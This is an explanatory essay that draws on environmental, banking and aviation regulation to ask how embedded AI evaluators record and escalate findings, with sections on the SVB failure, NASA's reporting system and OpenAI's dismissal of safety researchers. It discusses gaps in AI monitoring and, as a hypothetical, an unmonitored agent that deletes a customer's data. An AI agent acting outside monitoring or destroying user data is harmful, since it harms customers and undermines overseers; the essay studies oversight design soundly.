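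Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* explains that under EPA's Audit Policy, violators who report themselves can have certain penalties reduced or waived if they commit to regulating themselves in future. The 2000 policy sets nine conditions. The firm must discover the violation voluntarily, through an audit or a compliance system, and disclose it in writing within 21 days, before a regulator or anyone else would probably have found it. It must normally correct the violation within 60 days, take steps to prevent another and cooperate with EPA. A firm doesn't qualify if the violation caused serious harm, or if the firm committed a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years.

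A firm that meets all nine conditions avoids the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. If it meets all but systematic discovery, EPA cuts that part by 75 percent. EPA can still recover whatever the firm gained by not complying, so reporting a violation doesn't make it profitable.

This leniency is documented throughout. The firm discloses in writing, and under the 2024 definitions EPA replies with a letter or notice recording that the firm has certified the correction. Without these records, EPA couldn't apply the three-year rule, and a firm could get leniency for the same violation every year.

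Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. In the 2008 version of the study, they found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records but none at those with more troubled histories. Self-reports were therefore a useful signal, but regulators needed to know a facility's compliance history to interpret them.

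The firms chose to disclose, so managers who were already improving may have been more likely to come forward. Continued scrutiny also seems to help. In research on hundreds of facilities under the Clean Air Act, Short found that firms keep such promises under certain conditions, and that monitoring is more effective than warnings. But regulators tend to scrutinize firms less after they self-report.

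An AI auditor has no fines to reduce in return for self-reporting, but it can offer a smaller reward by stating in its report that the developer disclosed a problem and fixed it. This gives a developer some reason to disclose a problem it expects the auditor to find anyway.

### Choosing where to inspect in Gujarat

So far, flexibility has meant going easier on a firm after finding a violation. Officials also choose which firms to visit, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the value of that discretion. It was separate from a better-known experiment there on private auditors.

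*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a group of plants. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them. Compliance rose only slightly, which suggests that infrequent inspections were not the main reason plants polluted.

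The researchers thought that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. When officials chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those they expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. The costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to reach. In a 2014 version of the paper, the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

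To measure the value of the officials' judgment, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator and the plants behave, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. They then simulated what would happen if officials could no longer choose which plants to inspect. In the model, inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends partly on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of extra random visits comes directly from the data.

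The officials achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, and the researchers estimated that better monitoring would cut emissions further. An embedded evaluator with a few weeks at an AI company must likewise choose between sampling systems at random and following an engineer's hint about an older system whose logs never reach the monitoring software. The Gujarat results support following the hint, although a few random checks would help find problems that nobody has mentioned.

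Officials' choices about where to inspect are easier to review than their choices about what to record. If an official visits one plant ten times and another not at all, a supervisor can later compare the list of visits with the pollution data and judge whether the choice made sense. But when an official finds a violation and leaves it out of the file, no one else has the evidence to judge that decision. The omission also makes later inspections of the plant less likely.

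## What happened when bank supervisors kept their findings confidential?

American bank examiners put most of their concerns in writing but publish very few of them. They are the closest working model for embedded AI evaluators because they monitor the largest banks year-round, and some have traditionally worked inside the banks. The federal examiners work for the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). State agencies help supervise state-chartered banks.

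### From an observation to an order

Bank supervisors' main tool is the "matter requiring attention", or MRA. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, an MRA goes to the bank's managers and board in a written report, which describes the deficiency and how the bank would look once it was fixed. A more serious deficiency that the bank must fix first is a "matter requiring immediate attention", or MRIA. Examiners also give each bank confidential ratings.

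| Step | In writing? | Must the bank act? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Sometimes | No | No |
| MRA | Yes | Yes | No |
| MRIA (Federal Reserve only) | Yes | Yes, as a priority | No |
| Lower rating | Yes | Not directly, but a low rating can limit expansion | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Yes | Yes, but a court can't enforce it | No |
| Formal order or fine | Yes | Yes, and a court can enforce it | Usually |

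Examiners can skip steps, but most of their work never reaches the last row. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 457 MRAs and MRIs open at large institutions and another 1,161 at smaller American ones. Nearly all of these are private records, as earlier sections used the term.

An MRA is weaker than an order. Under the rule the OCC and FDIC issued in August 2026, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, a bank must correct the problem, but failing to do so isn't in itself an unsafe practice that the agencies can punish. An MRA gets its force from the stronger measures that can follow it. The agencies note that findings in examination reports and supervisory letters sometimes establish a record for a later enforcement action. An examiner who had raised the problem only in conversation would still have to build that record.

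### The agency owns the secret

Lawyers call the contents of these files confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes it as examination records and correspondence protected by legal privilege. The agencies regard it as their property even when the bank holds the copy. Someone who discloses it without permission can face prosecution under the federal law against taking government property.

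A bank may not publish its examiners' criticisms or advertise a good rating. Its customers therefore hear nothing from the examiners, but at least the bank can't show them only the favorable findings. The situation in AI is nearly the reverse. The developer controls what an evaluator may publish and can describe its own private analysis as it likes, as Anthropic did in its public statement about how far AI had sped up its research.

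Strict confidentiality rules have interfered with ordinary business. FDIC-supervised banks have generally needed approval before sharing confidential supervisory information, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). In the summer of 2026, both the FDIC and the OCC proposed relaxing their rules. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) lists six cases in which the OCC would let a bank share this information, including with affiliates and with American service providers that sign confidentiality agreements. The public would gain much less from the OCC's proposal. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that it includes a 25-year limit, after which information might lose its heightened protection.

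### Runs and candour

The oldest reason for keeping findings secret is to prevent bank runs. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $85 million in sound loans. It can pay everyone eventually, but if it had to sell the loans this week, it might get only 80 percent of their value, or $68 million, which would leave it $12 million short. Depositors who withdraw early are paid in full and those who come last lose money, so an uninsured depositor who expects others to withdraw has reason to withdraw first. Publishing a supervisor's criticism could start a run even if the fault was minor and half repaired.

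This argument mostly fails for AI developers. A customer who stops using a model doesn't reduce what is left for the other customers, so nobody needs to rush to leave before the others do. Bad news about safety may reduce a developer's sales or share price, but that happens to carmakers and drug companies too, and regulators don't usually hide their findings to prevent it.

One closer parallel is an unfixed monitoring gap, since publishing it could help someone exploit it. That danger mostly ends once the gap is fixed, but even an old criticism can cause a run on a bank, because depositors can't easily check whether it still applies.

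The other reason for confidentiality is candour. In explaining its proposal, the OCC (2026) weighed the transparency needed to hold it accountable against the dealings between banks and examiners that effective supervision depends on. Bank examiners need voluntary candour less than AI evaluators do, because Congress gave them the power to examine a bank's books and a banker who refuses faces consequences. An AI evaluator has only the access its contract gives and whatever people choose to mention. The candour argument is therefore stronger in AI than in banking, provided that confidentiality does make people more forthcoming, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

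Both arguments are about publishing findings. They don't justify leaving a finding out of the file, and bank supervisors have not treated them as a reason to do so.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. Its assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

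Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve, SVB's federal supervisor, published a review led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. At the end of 2025, the 16 American banks with more than $100 billion in assets that are not among the eight giants averaged about ten open findings each.

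Some of the 31 open findings may have been less alarming than the total suggests, though the important ones were not. Examiners often keep a finding open after the bank has fixed the problem, because they want to see that the fix lasts. *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that an inspector general has since found that Federal Reserve staff took "several months" to update their files after banks had resolved issues.

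In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about SVB's liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their cash. In May 2022 they issued three more about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit, and that August they lowered the bank's governance rating. They were more lenient about interest-rate risk, which contributed most to the bank's failure. They had noted weaknesses in how SVB modelled that risk in earlier examinations, but they issued a formal finding only in November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

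In August 2022, supervisors also began work on a memorandum of understanding with SVB, a private agreement one step less severe than a public order. It was still unfinished when the bank failed.

#### Why escalation was slow

Two of the four main conclusions of Barr's review (Federal Reserve, 2023) were that supervisors did not fully appreciate SVB's weaknesses as it grew, and that they did not do enough to get the weaknesses they found fixed quickly. SVB's management kept satisfactory ratings through 2021, and these were more reassuring than the details in the bank's file. As the bank grew, it also moved to a different supervisory team with tougher standards, and the new team needed time to form its own view.

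Bankregblog noted in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that Barr put part of the blame on a change in supervisory policy, which he thought had lowered standards and hindered effective work. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting and to spare banks unnecessary burden.

Other reviews reached different conclusions. The Federal Reserve's inspector general criticized the supervisory staff more harshly and, according to Davis Polk, did not blame a less assertive culture. It blamed lighter rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the procedures. Its preliminary report in April 2023 found that regulators had identified SVB's problems but did not escalate in time. Its later report, *More Timely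 Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed* (2024), concluded that the Federal Reserve's instructions were often unclear about when to move from a finding to stronger action, and recommended clearer criteria.

These explanations are compatible. A cautious examiner with vague instructions and superiors who want less friction will tend to write another finding instead of taking stronger action. The 31 findings show that recording a problem doesn't get it fixed by itself, which is a weakness in the case for private records. In terms of Scholz's enforcement game, SVB's supervisors were likely to detect problems but unlikely to impose serious consequences for them.

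#### What the public knew

Depositors had most of the financial facts. SVB's published accounts showed that its bonds had fallen in value by about as much as the bank's equity, and that insurance covered only a small part of its deposits. Depositors could not see the examiners' findings, the lower ratings or the draft agreement. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day.

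Supervisors could have downgraded SVB sooner, finished the agreement or issued an order without publishing any findings, so secrecy did not cause their failure to act. But it did prevent outsiders from asking why they hadn't acted. An analyst who knew about six liquidity findings in November 2021 could have asked the bank's executives about them, and a legislator could have asked the Federal Reserve.

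Publication would have been more likely to save SVB in late 2021 than at the end of 2022. In late 2021 interest rates were still near zero, and the bank could have sold its bonds for roughly what it had paid, so frightened depositors might have forced it to change course at a bearable cost. By the end of 2022 the bonds had lost value, and the same announcement might only have started the run a few months earlier. The argument for secrecy may therefore be much weaker at the start of a crisis, when the firm can still afford to fix the problem, than it is later.

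The examiners' written record made it possible to reconstruct all this, and people can still argue about it only because that record exists. The Federal Reserve released formerly confidential material with its review, which outsiders are still using against it. Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's old job, ordered another review because internal staff had done the first "on an expedited timeframe and limited scope", according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June, critics alleged that the firm hired for the new review has a significant conflict of interest. Bowman said in September that the new review's early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

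### When Congress made orders public

Until 1989, even formal orders against banks were generally confidential. Congress then required regulators to publish them, as part of its response to the savings-and-loan crisis. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares what regulators and banks did before and after the change.

After enforcement orders became public in 1989, bank regulators issued more of them, stepped in sooner, and relied more on signals that outsiders could also observe. These changes were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that regulators were considering how the public would see their actions. A supervisor who acted late had less reason to hope that nobody would notice, because when a bank failed, people could look up whether an order had come first.

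The orders also became more complex and used more standard wording. This is a drawback, because an examiner writing for journalists and opposing lawyers will use a template instead of being as blunt as they can be when writing only for the bank. Relying on public signals has a drawback too, because supervisors send examiners into a bank to find what the published accounts don't show.

Much as the run argument predicts, uninsured deposits fell at banks that received public orders, particularly when the press covered them. Banks under orders also failed faster than before, even though capital and loan quality improved. This could mean that publicity caused some banks to fail that might have survived, or that regulators stopped letting hopeless banks stay open while their losses grew. These explanations have opposite implications, and the faster rate of failure doesn't show which was more common.

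Some of the increase in orders might have happened without disclosure, because banks were failing in large numbers around 1989 and the same law gave regulators stronger powers. Kleymenova and Tomy ran several tests to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the crisis, but a single national change during a crisis can't provide the clean comparison that Johnson had with OSHA's press releases.

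The result about regulators applies to AI audits better than the result about deposits. Like the regulators, AI evaluators know that someone may later check what they did. The fall in deposits depends on customers being able to withdraw their money overnight.

### The same bank under two examiners

Informal handling depends on the supervisor's judgment. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found a way to measure how much that judgment matters. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Because the schedule is set in advance, the tougher supervisor isn't chosen for the worse banks, so researchers can compare the ratings that the two gave the same bank under the same rules.

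Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also behaved differently under federal examiners, reporting worse asset quality and holding more capital.

Leniency seems to have led to worse outcomes. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the government money they had received in the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many ways besides how strict their examiners are.

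Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Hiring honest people may therefore not prevent leniency. An honest examiner may worry about what a downgrade would do to a struggling town, and an honest AI evaluator may think that a safety-minded developer deserves some slack.

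Both supervisors kept their ratings secret, but they recorded them on the same scale. Nobody could have found the gap between the two sets of ratings if the examiners had only told the banks their views without writing them down. METR and Apollo Research could be compared in the same way if they took turns examining the same developer and recorded their judgments in a common format. If each company has only one evaluator, a mild report might mean that the company is safe or that the evaluator is lenient.

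### Fewer findings since 2025

American regulators are now narrowing what examiners may formally raise. In an October 2025 statement, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on significant threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to shortcomings in procedures and documents, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). It has since revised the statement twice, most recently on 24 September 2026. The first revision, in spring 2026, also tightened the standard for enforcement based on unsafe practices, which now requires an abnormally high probability of abnormal harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

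The OCC and FDIC went further and wrote their standards into a regulation, which took effect on 2 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join them but has comparable guidance. A new head of supervision at the Federal Reserve could withdraw that guidance quickly, but the OCC and FDIC would have to go through rulemaking again to undo their standards.

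Under the regulation, an examiner can issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law or for an imprudent practice. The practice must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or it must be one that could reasonably be expected, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, to materially harm them or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. For an enforcement action based on an unsafe practice, future harm must be "likely". The agencies refused to define "likely" as a percentage because they thought a number would give a false sense of precision.

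#### The case for the change

Supporters of the rule argue that examiners had been making rules in private. The American Action Forum describes MRAs as informal communications that often act as de facto mandates. One commenter on the rule complained that regulators had moved decisions from public rulemaking into confidential supervision of individual institutions. This is a serious objection to secret informal enforcement in general, because if an examiner tells ten banks to do something that no regulation requires, nobody outside can challenge it and other banks don't know about it.

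The agencies also believe that findings about paperwork distract banks from the risks that cause them to fail. The OCC expects its banks to save more than $100 million a year, mostly because it will issue fewer MRAs. An examiner must now support each MRA with objective facts and sound reasoning, which makes it easier for a bank to appeal. The OCC published its manual on MRAs for the first time alongside the rule, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reported, so outsiders can now read the standard, although the findings remain confidential.

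#### The case against

Critics who commented on the rule said that an examiner who waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. They worried about unlikely but very costly risks, and argued that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the claim about weak procedures did not match their experience as supervisors. They conceded that the narrower standard could delay them in discovering some risks, and in extreme cases contribute to a failure, but thought this unlikely.

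Both sides cite SVB. The agencies say that a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so an examiner could have issued an MRA about it under the new rule. That seems right, and poor planning for emergency funding would probably qualify too, since the agencies use it as an example of a risk to the insurance fund. The three findings of May 2022, which concerned the board, risk management and internal audit, are less certain to qualify. Under the new rule, an examiner would have had to connect those weaknesses to a foreseeable financial loss at a time when SVB still looked profitable.

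In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open MRA and MRIA concerning safety and soundness. It closes those that banks have fully remedied, and closes or downgrades those that don't fit the new principles. Closing a remedied finding makes the bank's record more accurate, but downgrading a problem the bank hasn't fixed improves the record without making the bank safer.

About 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024, according to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve attributes the jump in January 2026 to its new definition of "well-managed". Because individual banks' ratings are confidential, outsiders can't work out how much any bank really improved.

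#### An observation nobody may follow up

A weakness that falls short of an MRA becomes a supervisory observation. Under the new OCC and FDIC rule, the bank doesn't have to correct it or show it to the board. Examiners cannot ask for a plan to correct it, and they cannot track whether the bank acted on it outside their normal examination records. They can still consider the underlying facts when rating the bank. One commenter asked the agencies to let examiners escalate an observation that a bank had repeatedly ignored. The agencies declined, saying that the bank's managers should decide whether and how to improve unless an MRA or an order requires it.

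The monitoring gap in the invented example would probably be an observation under rules like these. The evaluator could write it down, but there would be no deadline and no check on day fifteen. If the manager let the repair stall for two years, the evaluator could not escalate for that reason alone and would have to wait until something else got worse.

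## Do people tell auditors more in confidence?

An engineer who stops talking when an evaluator starts taking notes may be afraid of being named, of being punished, or of what the company will face once the hazard is on record. Only the last fear calls for an off-the-record finding, because a hazard can be recorded while the engineer's name is withheld and punishment is waived. American aviation has recorded hazards this way for fifty years, protecting names and limiting punishment, and people in the industry submit about 100,000 written reports a year.

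### How NASA handles a pilot's report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA, United had no way to share its pilots' experience with other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. The next year it brought in NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, to run the programme. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as explaining that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

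NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report sent to this Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS):

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker submits a report online or by post, and NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a pressing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
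3. Analysts group reports about the same event and select some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter. It returns the strip with the reporter's name and the date stamp, which the reporter can keep as proof of having reported.
5. The anonymous account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would enlarge the painted "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway, although NASA had no authority to require this.

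Reporters also get some protection from punishment. Under a federal regulation that NASA (2016) quotes, the FAA won't use these reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn about a violation in another way, such as when a controller sees on radar that a pilot has accidentally climbed above an assigned altitude. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot shows that a report went to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation on file with the FAA in the previous five years.

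That last condition means the FAA can waive a penalty and still count the violation against the pilot later. A finding this year would rule out another waiver for five years, much as EPA's relief for self-reporting depends on a firm's recent history.

### What the number of reports can't prove

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had taken in 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

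These figures show that many people will describe a hazard in writing, often including their own mistakes, even though NASA may publish the account, but they don't show that flying became safer as a result. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the database as statistically valid, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

Suppose 1,000 hazardous events happen in one year and people report 10 percent of them. The next year only 800 happen, but reporting has become easier and people report 20 percent. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though hazards fall by a fifth. Reports can also fall for reasons other than better safety practices. Reports to ASRS fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

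It would also be hard to tell which protection persuades people to report. ASRS offers anonymity, a possible waiver of penalties and an independent recipient together, and all three became available nationwide at about the same time. A fair test of off-the-record findings would compare what similar employees told evaluators who kept anonymous notes with what they told evaluators who kept none. Nobody seems to have made this comparison in AI.

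An AI company would struggle to copy the anonymity, because a manager can often guess which engineer mentioned a monitoring gap. A report of a confusing taxiway could come from any of the thousands of pilots who have used it. The waiver can't easily be copied either. Pilots mainly fear the FAA, which can promise leniency itself, but an evaluator has no power over the employer that an engineer mainly fears.

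### Southwest Airlines kept flying

An airline can also report its own violations to the FAA and usually avoid a fine. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The airline should have grounded the aircraft until it had inspected them, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest accepted the disclosure while the planes kept flying.

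The Salt Lake Tribune reported in 2008 that the FAA alleged Southwest had made 1,451 flights with these aircraft after the disclosure. A congressional investigator quoted in the article said a former FAA employee had signed the airline's disclosure statement.

According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the FAA's own reviews had found by April 2007 that the inspector was complicit in letting the aircraft fly. The inspector general, who audits the FAA from outside, also criticised how the agency conducted internal reviews and followed up on them. The manager of the FAA's Southwest office later testified to Congress that the agency had abruptly removed him in May 2007, days after he reported the problem to his superiors. The FAA did not propose a fine, of $10.2 million, until March 2008, shortly before Congress held hearings. Southwest settled for $7.5 million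 a year later.

Southwest was candid with its regulator, at least about the missed inspections. It disclosed the hazard in writing, and the regulator agreed not to punish it. Defenders of informal handling hope for this exchange, but the repair was delayed because the person who should have insisted on it didn't. The written disclosure let investigators count the flights that came after it. If the airline had only telephoned the inspector, investigators would have had to rely on two people with good reasons to remember the call differently.

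The inspector general's *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008) called for better oversight of voluntary disclosure rather than its abolition. Congress took a similar approach in a 2012 law, which requires inspectors to verify that an airline is correcting the underlying cause of a disclosed violation and to check that the same cause hasn't led to an earlier one. A supervisor must also approve the disclosure. The law set up an office to investigate safety complaints from FAA employees and others. Separately, the FAA restricted airlines from using its recent former inspectors to represent them before the agency.

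An AI evaluator could adopt the first of these checks without a new law by keeping a finding open until someone other than the responsible manager has tested the repair. Employers that use confidential workplace consultation in the United States must similarly correct serious hazards to keep their protection from enforcement.

### Why a company might prefer a phone call

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and can subpoena them from outsiders such as evaluators. A non-disclosure agreement generally doesn't prevent this. Government investigators can also demand documents. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks.

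Suppose the evaluator in the invented example records the monitoring gap on 3 March, and the manager promises to close it by 17 March. In June, a still-unmonitored agent deletes a customer's data. The evaluator's entry gives the customer's lawyers most of what they need to show that the developer knew about the gap and failed to act, which makes negligence easier to prove. If the developer consciously ignored a serious danger, it may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the customer's losses.

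Even if nobody wrote anything down, the lawyers can still question the engineer, the manager and the evaluator under oath. A spoken warning has no special legal protection, but it is harder to discover than a written one and more likely to be forgotten.

The entry could also help the developer. If the manager closed the gap on 12 March and an unrelated fault caused the damage in June, the entry would show that the company had responded promptly to a warning. The legal risk of a written finding therefore falls most heavily on companies that leave hazards unrepaired, and these companies benefit most when an evaluator agrees to write nothing because of that risk.

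#### What privilege covers

Companies sometimes involve a lawyer in the hope of keeping a finding out of court. The two main protections in American law are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent with a strong enough need can sometimes obtain the factual parts of work product.

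| What the customer's lawyers want | Is it usually protected? |
|---|---|
| The manager's confidential email asking a company lawyer about liability for the gap | Yes |
| The fact that the gap existed, and when the manager learned of it | No |
| The monitoring software's ordinary logs | No |
| A technical report that a lawyer commissioned because of an expected lawsuit | Often |
| The evaluator's routine audit notes | No |
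| What the engineer told the evaluator in conversation | No |

The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A manager can refuse to reveal what they wrote to the lawyer about a safety gap, but not whether they knew about it. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering email doesn't make it privileged.

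After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant to report on the breach, and argued that this made the report protected work product. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, largely because Capital One already had a similar contract with Mandiant and would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer that commissions regular safety audits would probably face the same objection.

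Showing legal advice to an outside evaluator usually waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose and may survive if the evaluator isn't an adversary and is expected to keep the material confidential. A federal statute lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. AI developers have no equivalent protection when they share material with private evaluators, so their lawyers have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators read.

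A developer could have its lawyers hire the evaluator to help them give legal advice, which might bring the work under privilege. The developer would then control the privilege and could prevent publication, so the audit might be useful to the company but would do little for the public.

An evaluator also can't easily copy NASA and destroy the originals. Once people can reasonably expect a lawsuit, they generally have to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise those who don't. An evaluator who wants to protect engineers would do better to leave unnecessary names out of the notes from the start.

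### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings.

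OpenAI said in a public statement that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company has not published the details of the violations.

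The researchers say they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes the METR investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time". Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he removed sensitive details from materials, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

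Later accounts added detail but did not settle the dispute. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) described a letter in which twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and why that justified firing them. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt were set to use disappearing messages. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the investigation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs.

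People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them doesn't prove that anyone leaked anything. But once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. A dated summary of what Korbak was allowed to tell METR, and what he did tell it, might have protected all of them.

The case also shows that an evaluator can promise confidentiality but can't stop an employer from investigating or dismissing the employee who spoke. Even if METR had kept every remark out of its notes, OpenAI could still have learned about the conversations from the employees or their devices.

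The researchers say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it. Nobody has measured the effect, though, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their case. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In November, OpenAI announced pilot terms under which it gives certain employees advance approval to talk to assessors. The terms give those employees a clearer answer but may make everyone else more cautious.

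OpenAI has its own reasons to want rules, because outside safety researchers often know people at rival companies and a model's design can be very valuable. The attestation rule limits what Apollo may publish from a conversation, but it can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

### Whom may an employee safely tell?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The best reason for his view is that such a law could let an employee hand trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation. That reason is less persuasive when the company has invited the evaluator in and bound it to confidentiality.

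California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, added whistleblower protections specific to AI. A frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

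This might not help the engineer in the invented example. The act's protection against retaliation covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and an engineer who knows about an old system may not have that job. One monitoring gap also may not be a substantial enough danger to qualify. California's older whistleblower law covers employees more generally, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and the gap is quite possibly legal.

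Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. The act might protect a covered employee who reported a grave danger to testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the Center is a federal body, but it would not protect the same employee for telling METR.

European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act internally, to the authorities or, in some circumstances, publicly. It also covers contractors and their staff, who could include embedded evaluators. But it too protects only reports about breaches of law, so an engineer who mentions a dangerous but lawful gap still depends mostly on the employer's goodwill.

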